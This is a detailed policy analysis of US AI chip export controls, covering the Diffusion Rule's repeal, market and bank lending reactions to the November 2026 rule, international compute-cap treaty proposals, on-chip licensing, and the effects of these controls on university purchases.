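Glueck wanted BIS to list the uses it feared and the users it distrusted, and to leave everyone else alone. A blacklist does this with the least burden on other companies. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, along with six related firms. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host or serve any of the seven. This required almost nothing of honest companies. But officials must first identify the culprit, who may by then have had the chips for years and can set up a new company.

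Vetting every large buyer in advance closes some of that gap, but it requires much more information than counting chips. The seller has to learn who ultimately owns the customer, what the customer will run and whether either has changed since. Vetting may therefore replace the paperwork that critics of quantity rules object to with a different kind.

The Trump administration prefers to negotiate with individual countries. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* describes President Trump as seeing chip exports as leverage in those talks. A negotiated deal, unlike a uniform cap of 50,000 H100s, can reflect how well a government polices its ports and what it offers in return. Turning such deals into a general policy has been harder. The draft of March 2026, which an industry source called "diffusion 2.0", was the sixth version and ran to 129 pages. The Commerce Department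 talked of formalising its approach in the Gulf, while a White House official told Axios that the draft didn't reflect the president's views.

Another idea is to sell foreign customers complete American systems. A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer packages of chips, servers, models, security and applications. Glueck had argued that American companies should flood the world market and leave Chinese competitors without customers. A country that runs American software on American chips would find it expensive to switch, and the sales contract could include security terms.

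The same dependence worries the customer. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government departments in allied countries lost them without warning. That order concerned models, and a chip already installed in Warsaw can't be switched off in the same way. But a government that buys the whole package gets the models too, and would have good reason to ask what happens if Washington changes its mind.

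### The market after the November 2026 rule

The remote-access control in BIS's November 2026 rule depends on who uses the computing power and for what purpose, which is part of what the critics asked for. The rule also requires licences for five countries but sets no national caps, so its effects are better evidence of the burden of licensing and vetting than of the burden of caps.

The most cited figure is a 7% fall in rental prices, from Liquid Compute's own index, which Bloomberg reported on 25 November and Stan summarised. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November. Jain expects further falls, because operators that had planned to serve Chinese companies now have spare capacity. But the comparison starts more than two weeks before BIS released the rule, so some of the fall may have come before the release. The price was also still 58% higher than a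 year earlier, when it was $4.55. The Taiwanese newspaper *China Times*, citing supply chain sources, put the wait for new B300 orders at 26 to 40 weeks, which doesn't suggest a glut.

Sellers reportedly soon went further than the rule requires. A data centre may still supply Chinese companies with up to 12 million TPP without a licence. But CNBC, citing two people, reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told some cloud firms they would supply nothing if any of the capacity was for Chinese customers. By contrast, Nvidia's own earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Sellers must spend money to check whether a customer is under 12 million TPP, and a mistake may cost them much more. If the report is right, the effective limit for those cloud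 firms is now zero.

Buyers with no Chinese customers have also had trouble getting servers. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in *Chosun Biz*, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order.

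Banks reacted within days. The largest known cases come from reports by Bloomberg and Reuters:

| Borrower or project | Loan | What happened | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Lenders' checks delayed | Bloomberg |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | A bank asked further questions | Bloomberg |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank dropped out | Bloomberg |
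| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A fund withdrew | Bloomberg |
| Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company | Up to $3.1 billion | Sale of shares in the loan to other lenders stalled | Reuters |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | About $600 million | Lenders asked whether it needs a licence | Reuters |

*美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, details the first four deals. They total $7.8 billion, the figure that *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to Bloomberg. Bridge accounts for 85% of that, so the total mostly reflects one borrower's troubles. Bridge's lenders also had a reason to be careful apart from the rule, because Bridge used to supply Megaspeed. By 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Citi and JPMorgan had added terms on chip exports to Bridge's loan, according to a Bloomberg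 report summarised in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Faisal found no report that any of the four deals had been cancelled.

*New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes cases that are more useful to the critics. Nvidia itself is helping to develop Zankore, along with Nokia and the Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Zankore's lenders want to know whether it can legally bring the chips into Indonesia, and what happens if Washington delays, refuses or withdraws a licence. PaleBlueDot is a Californian company whose South Korean site would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. It may need a licence unless Xiaohongshu uses the chips for recommendations, which the rule exempts. A lawyer in Singapore told Reuters that lenders may insist on seeing a licence before releasing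 money for chips. An operator that loses its main customer could still owe interest on its loans and payments for construction and reserved electricity.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis gives a larger figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business "delayed or cancelled" since the rule. This figure combines postponed and lost contracts, and the difference is important because operators have until February to get licences. It also can't be added to the loans, because some of them may have been meant to fund the same contracts.

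Bankers and analysts cited by Reuters did not think lenders were abandoning the region. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to the data company Dealogic. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total can't show how lending has changed since.

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% (123.5 billion ringgit) of the investment Malaysia's government approved in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa quotes an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project who thought up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager said operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, to lock in the price, and had set half of it aside for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity might never have been built, whatever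 the rules. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's boom, said investors had become choosier but had not left. Tan expected that projects would struggle to get funding if they rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way of complying with the US rules.

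## Proposals to limit computing power in every country

Supporters and critics of the Diffusion Rule mostly agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, but disagreed about whether limiting chip exports would help. A smaller group thinks the race itself is the danger. They argue that if nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people, it matters little which country builds one first, so a limit must also apply to American data centres.

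Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had supported the Diffusion Rule, has drafted a treaty that would ban it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* why the treaty would have to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

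Few governments are close to agreeing. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow frontier development, saying that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who made the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit on both countries might not be achievable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), also at MIRI, makes the more modest request that governments keep track of chips now so that they could still restrain AI later, because chips that have spread to thousands of owners are hard to find again.

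### Sixteen chips: the MIRI draft

The draft would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a total TPP of about 253,000. A cluster would also qualify if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Ten of Nvidia's H200s would exceed that, because each has 141 gigabytes. Chips in one place count together, so three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would be a cluster even if they weren't connected.

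Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register the location, type and quantity of their chips with a new international technical body. It would update the register every 90 days and would need the body's approval before chips moved. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a bigger site and use them over a network.

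The technical body would coordinate inspections, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and so would using more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. A developer planning to use more than 10²² would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods on an approved list and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

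Under these limits, small users could still own up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, train models with up to 10²² operations without approval, and run existing models. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long training would take. At half their top speed for 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They also thought that very few individuals owned that many chips and that a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They call their figures best guesses and say the chip limit might have to fall to eight.

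### Higher limits, and a register of every chip

*Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an agreement between the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips. Small clusters would be exempt. Other chip holders would count the computation and report it to a national agency and to an international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Later, the hardware would report directly to the international agency. That agency would agree limits with the member countries and could lower them as training methods improved.

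According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals, Aguirre's plan would require licences for clusters faster than 10¹⁸ operations per second and forbid those faster than 10²⁰. Those speeds correspond to about 1,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running at 16-bit precision. The comparison lists neither on-site inspectors nor a method of finding undeclared sites among Aguirre's measures, so the plan relies heavily on honest reporting until the hardware can do the reporting itself.

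*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of all high-performance AI chips. Each chip would get an identifier at the factory, and the register would record each later owner, location and declared use. There is no minimum cluster size, so even a laboratory with one H100 would appear in the register. Chipmakers would report their output, and governments would set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Export authorities could limit how many chips each buyer may purchase. An international body would keep the register, and certified outside auditors would visit AI laboratories and large data centres.

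The paper doesn't specify how many chips a small buyer could have. It doesn't firmly choose a training limit either, though it mentions 10²⁵ operations and 10²⁰ operations per second as figures that other proposals often use. A government that adopted the paper's whole system of registers and audits would still have to decide whom to restrict.

The table also includes *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in April 2025. The table converts computing speeds into numbers of H100s using the chip's 16-bit speed. Using its 8-bit speed would halve those numbers.

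| Proposal | Smallest cluster under monitoring or licensing | Largest cluster allowed | Largest training run allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Just over 16 H100s | No limit, if monitored | 10²⁴ operations |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations |
| *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Every chip registered | Not fixed | 10²⁵ mentioned as an example |

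### How these limits differ from export tiers

The Diffusion Rule would have let an American company build clusters of any size at home. A worldwide limit would affect the United States more than any other country, because it has most of the world's AI data centre capacity. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors could visit a data centre in Texas. The draft keeps export controls for countries that refuse to join. Chip sales to those countries would face a presumption of denial, while sales between members would have a presumption of approval.

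BIS's thresholds were also far higher than MIRI's. The small-order allowance of 2025 would have let one buyer import 1,699 H100s a year, about 106 times the MIRI limit. BIS thought a buyer of that size posed little danger, but at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week, which MIRI's treaty would forbid. In partner countries, BIS would have asked for a copy of a buyer's certificate at 253 million TPP, a thousand times the level at which MIRI wants inspectors.

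A university department would have had no trouble buying 24 H100s under the 2025 rule, but under the MIRI draft it would have to declare the cluster and might have to give up physical possession of it. Barnett would go further in one respect, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centres, whereas the 2025 allowance made small purchases the easiest kind.

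### Finding the hidden chips

A limit of 16 chips would be hard to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling units on a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A computer program trained to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, including a university cluster.

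That is one program tested on a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the gap is very large. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, again at half speed, and even 1,000 could do it in 12 days. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

Scher and colleagues accept that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They would rely on sales records, interviews with data centre technicians, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because so few factories make them that inspectors could follow each one from the production line. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about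 a million would remain unaccounted for after further searching.

A treaty could still work despite some hidden clusters if 10²⁴ operations aren't enough to train a dangerous model. MIRI therefore set the limit low, at about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used to train its V3 model. But the safety margin shrinks as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and it offers no protection against models that already exist. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even a 16-chip limit is therefore too high to stop someone from running a dangerous model.

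### Countries that refuse or cheat

A country that secretly kept training while others stopped could gain a great advantage. China also has little reason to sign a deal that preserves America's lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept permanent second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. The MIRI draft does give both countries the same training limit, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as one of its drawbacks.

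Under the proposal, members would first respond to cheating with inspections and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the offender's AI project by other means, which Barnett says might include military force. Barnett also cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

Nuclear treaties are an awkward precedent, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The world has lived with those failures, but Scher and colleagues say that their treaty can't allow even one. Yet it would leave AI chips in existence, so a country that withdrew could start training quickly. They considered destroying the chips to slow such a country down, but decided that the benefit wasn't clearly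 worth losing the chips' other uses.

### Power over everyone else's research

The MIRI draft would make the United States and China the only initial members of its executive council, each with a veto. An Indian or Brazilian laboratory planning a medium-sized training run would need both countries to agree. Governments would also track where AI researchers work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse this power, but think the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence it can control, they expect perhaps one to ten people to end up in charge of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards, and would let the council admit more countries. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less convincing for anyone who doesn't, because the draft would definitely concentrate power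 in order to prevent a concentration that might never happen.

### What science would lose

Besides limiting chips, the draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose AI and ways to spread training across many sites. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish the prohibited parts. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after the second to give the same protection.

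These proposals would leave research in medicine, materials and climate science unrestricted, and could allow larger training runs for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they would stop. But their definition of a monitored cluster includes every supercomputer, so many scientists who don't work on general-purpose AI would be subject to inspection. Officials would also have to decide what to do if a more efficient training method developed for weather models worked equally well for chatbots.

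Other advocates of controls would avoid much of this burden. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think it is easier and better to focus on the few developers with very large clusters, often more than 100,000 H100s, than on start-ups and academics. That would spare nearly every laboratory, but it depends on smaller clusters staying harmless.

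### Usage licences built into chips

Chips could enforce some of these limits themselves. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which is a short message that the regulator signs with a secret digital key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which small circuits on the chip check the signature and add to a usage allowance. The allowance falls as the chip calculates, and when it runs out, the owner needs a new licence. The chip generates random numbers to prevent the reuse of old licences. It doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can load the licence from a physical device.

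An H100 at its top 8-bit speed performs about 5 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. If a regulator issued a laboratory 16 licences each month, each allowing that many operations, the laboratory could do no more work than 16 chips running at top speed, however many chips it owned. The regulator could also refuse to renew a licence if a chip changed hands unlawfully. But each chip would count only its own work, so a group could still divide a large training run among several licence holders.

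Ten thousand of these security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space on the chip isn't the obstacle. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software. Al Ramiah and colleagues report an estimate that manufacturers could add a basic licensing system to existing chips through a software update within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Secure versions need new hardware, which is still years away. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting chips from physical tampering by governments as an unsolved problem.

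The MIRI draft therefore starts with human inspectors. Scher and colleagues think two to five years of development might produce chips secure enough to monitor remotely, and laboratories could then keep their registered clusters on their own premises.

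## Universities and research institutions as buyers

When the Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule, it presented the small-order allowance as good for science. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders, "especially those being placed by universities, medical institutions, and research organizations", were for no more than about 1,700 advanced chips.

The claim is plausible, but the White House gave no figures for it and the rule has no data on orders. The closest figure is for paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to add 800 submissions across all its forms, but this is unlikely to include small orders. Sellers had to email BIS a certificate for every shipment under the allowance, but BIS noted with its estimate that licence exceptions rarely require submissions, so it probably didn't count those emails.

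### Most orders, few of the chips

Suppose chip makers receive 1,000 orders in a year, 950 for 64 chips each and 50 for 20,000 each. The small orders are 95% of all orders but under 6% of the chips. An allowance for small orders could therefore spare nearly every buyer a licence application while keeping most of the world's computing power under control, as BIS wanted.

The White House also counted orders, whereas the rule counted what each buyer received in a calendar year. A cloud company that buys 1,000 H100s a month places twelve small orders a year, but the second would take it over the annual limit. BIS would have needed yearly totals for each buyer in the middle group of countries to check whether the allowance would have covered most of them. Orders from universities in the United States and partner countries are irrelevant to that check because those universities seldom needed the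 allowance.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

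Governments are important customers too, but their spending doesn't necessarily help their universities. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate in their national interest. Sales to these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks companies own most of the projects.

All this fits the White House's claim, because if a few very large buyers buy most of the chips, the thousands of others probably place small orders. But it doesn't show how many of those others are universities.

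### How much computing power academics have

Public laboratories used to own the biggest AI supercomputers. In January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the most AI chips of the ten most powerful systems, with 27,648. By March 2025, the company xAI's Colossus had the most, with 200,000 far better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership.

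The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year over that period, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them grows about eightfold in six years. The largest known public machine in 2025, El Capitan, had 22% of Colossus's performance, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so the figures for public machines overstate the computing power available to university researchers.

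The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the systems in its scope. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share may be lower than 15%. The figures classify machines by owner, so they don't capture academics' use of company machines rented through cloud services.

There is less evidence on individual researchers. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The team also showed that a small laboratory can use fewer chips if it trains for longer. They used four chips for 18 days to reproduce a language model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had originally taken 64 chips three days to train. The survey sample is small, but if it is at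 all typical, most academics are short of money and far below any export threshold.

The exceptions are national research machines, which many institutions share. The table lists the chip counts published by their operators and includes Princeton's cluster, which is large for a single university, for comparison. All four machines use H100 processors, three of them in a module called the GH200 that pairs each H100 with an ordinary processor.

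| Machine | Country | AI chips | Total TPP | Share of one year's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University's cluster | United States | 300 | 4.7 million | 18% |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 | 86 million | 3.2 times |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 | 170 million | 6.3 times |
| JUPITER | Germany | about 24,000 | about 380 million | 14 times |

### A copy of Alps

Alps was the only machine in the table located in a middle-group country. ETH Zurich, a federal university, runs it through the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and weather forecasters and scientists across the country use it. Most of its chips arrived in 2024. The Diffusion Rule did not count chips exported before 2025, so it would not have affected the existing machine.

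At 1,699 H100s a year, ETH would have needed seven calendar years to buy the 10,752 chips for a second Alps under the allowance, and the first chips would have been obsolete by then. The seller would probably have applied for a licence instead, and the machine would have used more than a fifth of Switzerland's cap, leaving less for every Swiss company without validated status. ETH could also have sought validated status itself, since BIS opened it to "entities" and not only companies, but it would then have had to meet the security conditions in an academic building.

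Whether the limit would have held back Swiss research depends on what Alps is used for. In September 2025 ETH, its sister university EPFL and the supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model trained on Alps. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of top 16-bit speed, the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes, 1,699 H100s could do that in about three and a half months. One year's allowance would thus have been enough to train a national language model, provided that weather forecasters and all other users ran their work elsewhere during those months.

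BIS also had a reason to look at a machine this size, since Alps could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two months if it ran at full speed on 8-bit numbers. Nobody suspects ETH of wanting to do this, and Alps has only about a twentieth as many chips as Colossus had in 2025, but BIS had chosen to judge buyers by the quantity they bought.

### A department that wants 64 chips

The allowance looks generous for smaller purchases. A computer science department in Lisbon buying eight servers with eight H100s each would have used 1 million TPP, less than 4% of the annual limit and under a third of the level at which the seller had to notify BIS before shipping. No official would have had to approve the order, which matters when a department's grant is about to expire.

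The certificate is complicated because the limit applied to the university as a whole. If the medical school had already taken delivery of 400 H100s that year and the central computing service 1,250, the department's 64 would have brought the total to 1,714, which is 15 over the limit. The university would have had to keep a running count across faculties that buy their own equipment. This would be easier for a company with one purchasing office than for a university where professors spend their own grants.

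The ban on distributors could have caused more trouble than the limit. Many universities buy computers from a local dealer, often under a contract that fixes the suppliers in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed shipments under the exception to pass through an "intermediate consignee", such as a freight agent, but excluded exports "made through distributors" and resale inside the destination country. If a Lisbon dealer had imported servers and sold them to a university, the sale would not have qualified, even for a single chip.

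The department could have asked the manufacturer to sell to it directly, if its procurement rules allowed that. Otherwise the order would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused if large buyers had already filled Portugal's cap. Portuguese universities had needed no licence before the rule, so for them it was hardly the "improvement over the status quo" that the White House promised. That phrase fits a university in Kazakhstan much better, because its suppliers had needed a licence for every H100.

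BIS barred sales through distributors because distributors can sell their stock to anyone, and a certificate from the final owner offers little assurance if the chips pass through two other companies first. BIS could have kept most of the bar's protection by letting a distributor handle the sale while the manufacturer shipped the chips to the address on the certificate.

### Who owns a shared machine

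BIS seems to have had companies in mind when it wrote the definitions, but research institutions often own equipment jointly or through the state. The binding text gave one allowance to "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of the chips and didn't mention governments. If Brazil's federal government had counted as the parent of the country's 69 federal universities, they would have shared 1,699 H100s a year, or about 24 each. A university that is a separate legal person and holds title to its equipment is probably its own ultimate owner, but a cautious supplier might have wanted BIS to confirm that.

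A consortium raises the opposite problem. If three Baltic universities had set up a joint association to own a machine, the association might have had its own allowance on top of theirs. This would have helped honest scientists, but dishonest buyers could have used the same method to multiply their quotas. The text gives no way to divide the chips among the universities if each owned a third of the machine. Only owners headquartered in the United States or a partner country could count their chips against the operator's allowance instead, so a German foundation could have placed servers at a university in Nairobi this way, but a Latvian one could not.

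As written, the partner exception did not cover new chips for JUPITER, Europe's largest public research machine, even though it stands in Germany, a partner country where large purchases were supposed to be almost free of restrictions. The exception applied only if the owner's headquarters were also in a partner country. JUPITER's owner is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers. EuroHPC has its headquarters in Luxembourg, which was not on the partner list.

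EuroHPC could have used the small-order allowance, but all its machines across Europe would have had to share one. Its suppliers would have needed licences for any chips above that allowance. BIS said it would presume approval for end users located in partner countries, so JUPITER would very likely have got its chips, though only after paperwork that US officials presumably did not intend to require. A EuroHPC machine in Greece or Portugal would also have been subject to the national cap.

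### One big purchase every five years

Companies that rent out chips add to their stock continually, whereas a university is more likely to win a grant, buy one machine through a single tender and run it for about five years. Universities also have good reason to buy all their chips at once, because large calculations run best on identical chips connected by a single network.

An annual allowance suits universities that buy steadily, but not those that make one large purchase. A university in Warsaw that buys 1,699 H100s every year for five years ends up with 8,495 without ever applying for a licence. One that buys 5,000 in the first year and none afterwards ends up with far fewer, but needs a licence for most of them because unused allowance does not carry over between years. Splitting delivery between December and January would help, but would still cover only 3,398 chips.

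BIS could have let buyers pool five years' allowance, or 134.5 million TPP. That would have covered Isambard-AI but not Alps, and it would have weakened the control. At top 8-bit speed, the 8,495 chips in a five-year allowance could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks, whereas the 1,699 in a one-year allowance would take 11 months. A dishonest buyer could also divert five years' worth of chips before anybody noticed.

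### Universities with military ties

The White House said academic orders were for "clearly innocuous purposes", but some universities do weapons research, and several in China have bought restricted chips. In January 2024 Reuters reported on Chinese tender documents showing purchases completed after the 2022 American ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States had placed under export restrictions over its military links, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, also under restrictions, bought one in December 2022. Tsinghua University bought about 80 after the ban.

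The buyers were in China, so neither the 2025 allowance nor any academic exemption proposed since would have made these sales legal. Harbin's six A100s had a total TPP of about 30,000, roughly a thousandth of the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance. BIS has said that even purchases of this size matter for Chinese military and intelligence services. If so, any small-order limit high enough to be useful to a university would also allow purchases this small. To block them, the allowance relied on excluding certain countries and certain listed users, whatever the quantity.

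A university can also buy under another name. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty over sales of chip-design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university, which belongs to the Chinese military, had been buying under the name of a "CAD Center". Sellers of AI chips face the same difficulty when they have to decide whether a customer is a genuine research institute.

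The more likely abuse of an academic exemption would involve a real university in a third country, which could buy 1,000 H100s for its own laboratories and then give a partner institution in China remote access. In 2025 BIS did not regard remote use as an export. On the certificate, the university had to state only whether it would pass the chips themselves to a prohibited user or use, and did not have to mention its research partners. Applicants for validated status did have to disclose their dealings with Chinese government and military organisations, so BIS already had suitable questions but chose not to ask small buyers.

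### Exempting by size or by type of buyer

BIS based the exemption on a limit on total processing performance (TPP) rather than on whether the buyer is a university, which is simpler to administer. A seller can add up TPP from a data sheet but would struggle to judge whether an institute in an unfamiliar country is really academic. The limit also treats a 20-person start-up the same as a 20-person laboratory.

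The rule did contain one exemption by type of buyer, for manufacturers, which shows how hard such exemptions are to draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited it to a "private sector end user", meaning either an individual who is not acting for a foreign government or a commercial firm that no foreign government controls. This excludes a public university developing AI hardware, and also a private university run as a charity, because it isn't a commercial firm. A definition of research institutions would have to settle whether to include organisations with commercial ties, such as hospitals that sell their data, university spin-off companies, and national laboratories that rent spare capacity to industry.

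The table compares the 2025 allowance with two alternatives for buyers in the middle group. It assumes that each buyer orders directly from the manufacturer and has made no other purchases.

| Buyer | Yearly allowance, as in 2025 | Five years' allowance pooled | Exemption for research institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A department buying 64 H100s | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| A university buying 5,000 once in five years | Licence | No licence | No licence |
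| A copy of Alps | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| A start-up buying 500 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| A university buying 1,000 that has a partner in Chinese military research | No licence | No licence | No licence, unless officials check its partners |

An exemption by type of buyer makes much difference only for machines of several thousand chips. Few such machines exist, they cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and governments usually announce them. BIS could therefore review each one individually without burdening other buyers, which makes an open-ended academic exemption hard to justify. The size limit was ample for ordinary departments, but they needed permission to buy through a dealer and a clear statement of who owns the chips. Both changes would also have helped hospitals and small companies.

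### Where academic buyers stand after November 2026

The small-order allowance no longer exists. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, lists the exception by name among the provisions that BIS deleted on 19 November 2026. What a university needs now depends on where it is:

- In Switzerland, Portugal or Poland, a university can buy any number of H100s without a licence, directly or through a dealer. A copy of Alps needs no permission either.
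- In Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, a university's supplier needs a licence for a single H100.
- In Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and other countries that BIS brought under control in 2023, suppliers need a licence for any quantity, as they did before the Diffusion Rule.

The exemption for American-owned buyers in the second group of countries may extend to universities. BIS's summary refers to "companies", but Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", which seems to include a campus that an American university owns in Singapore. The National University of Singapore or a public hospital in São Paulo would still need a licence.

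These universities can still rent chips from the American cloud companies that the exemption covers, but renting is a poor substitute for a laboratory with a one-off equipment grant and no budget for monthly bills. The small-order reasoning of 2025 does not explain why 64 chips at a Brazilian university became a concern in 2026. BIS says these countries carry a higher risk of diversion, which is a claim about the country rather than the buyer.

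Universities also have to consider the 12 million TPP limit on supplying computing power to customers from China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes these customers both as "companies", which would exclude universities such as Tsinghua, and as "an entity", the word used in Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. "Entity" is broader, and the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, includes many universities. A data centre renting 800 H100s to a Chinese university should therefore assume that the limit applies.

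The same control could affect research centres that give computing time away, because BIS's description covers providing access, directly or indirectly, and doesn't mention payment. If a Swiss centre let a Chinese climate institute use 800 H100s, the centre's chips might need a licence, since BIS exempted commercial recommender systems but not open scientific research. A Chinese doctoral student enrolled in Zurich would be treated differently, because the control depends on where the institution is headquartered, and the student works for a Swiss one.

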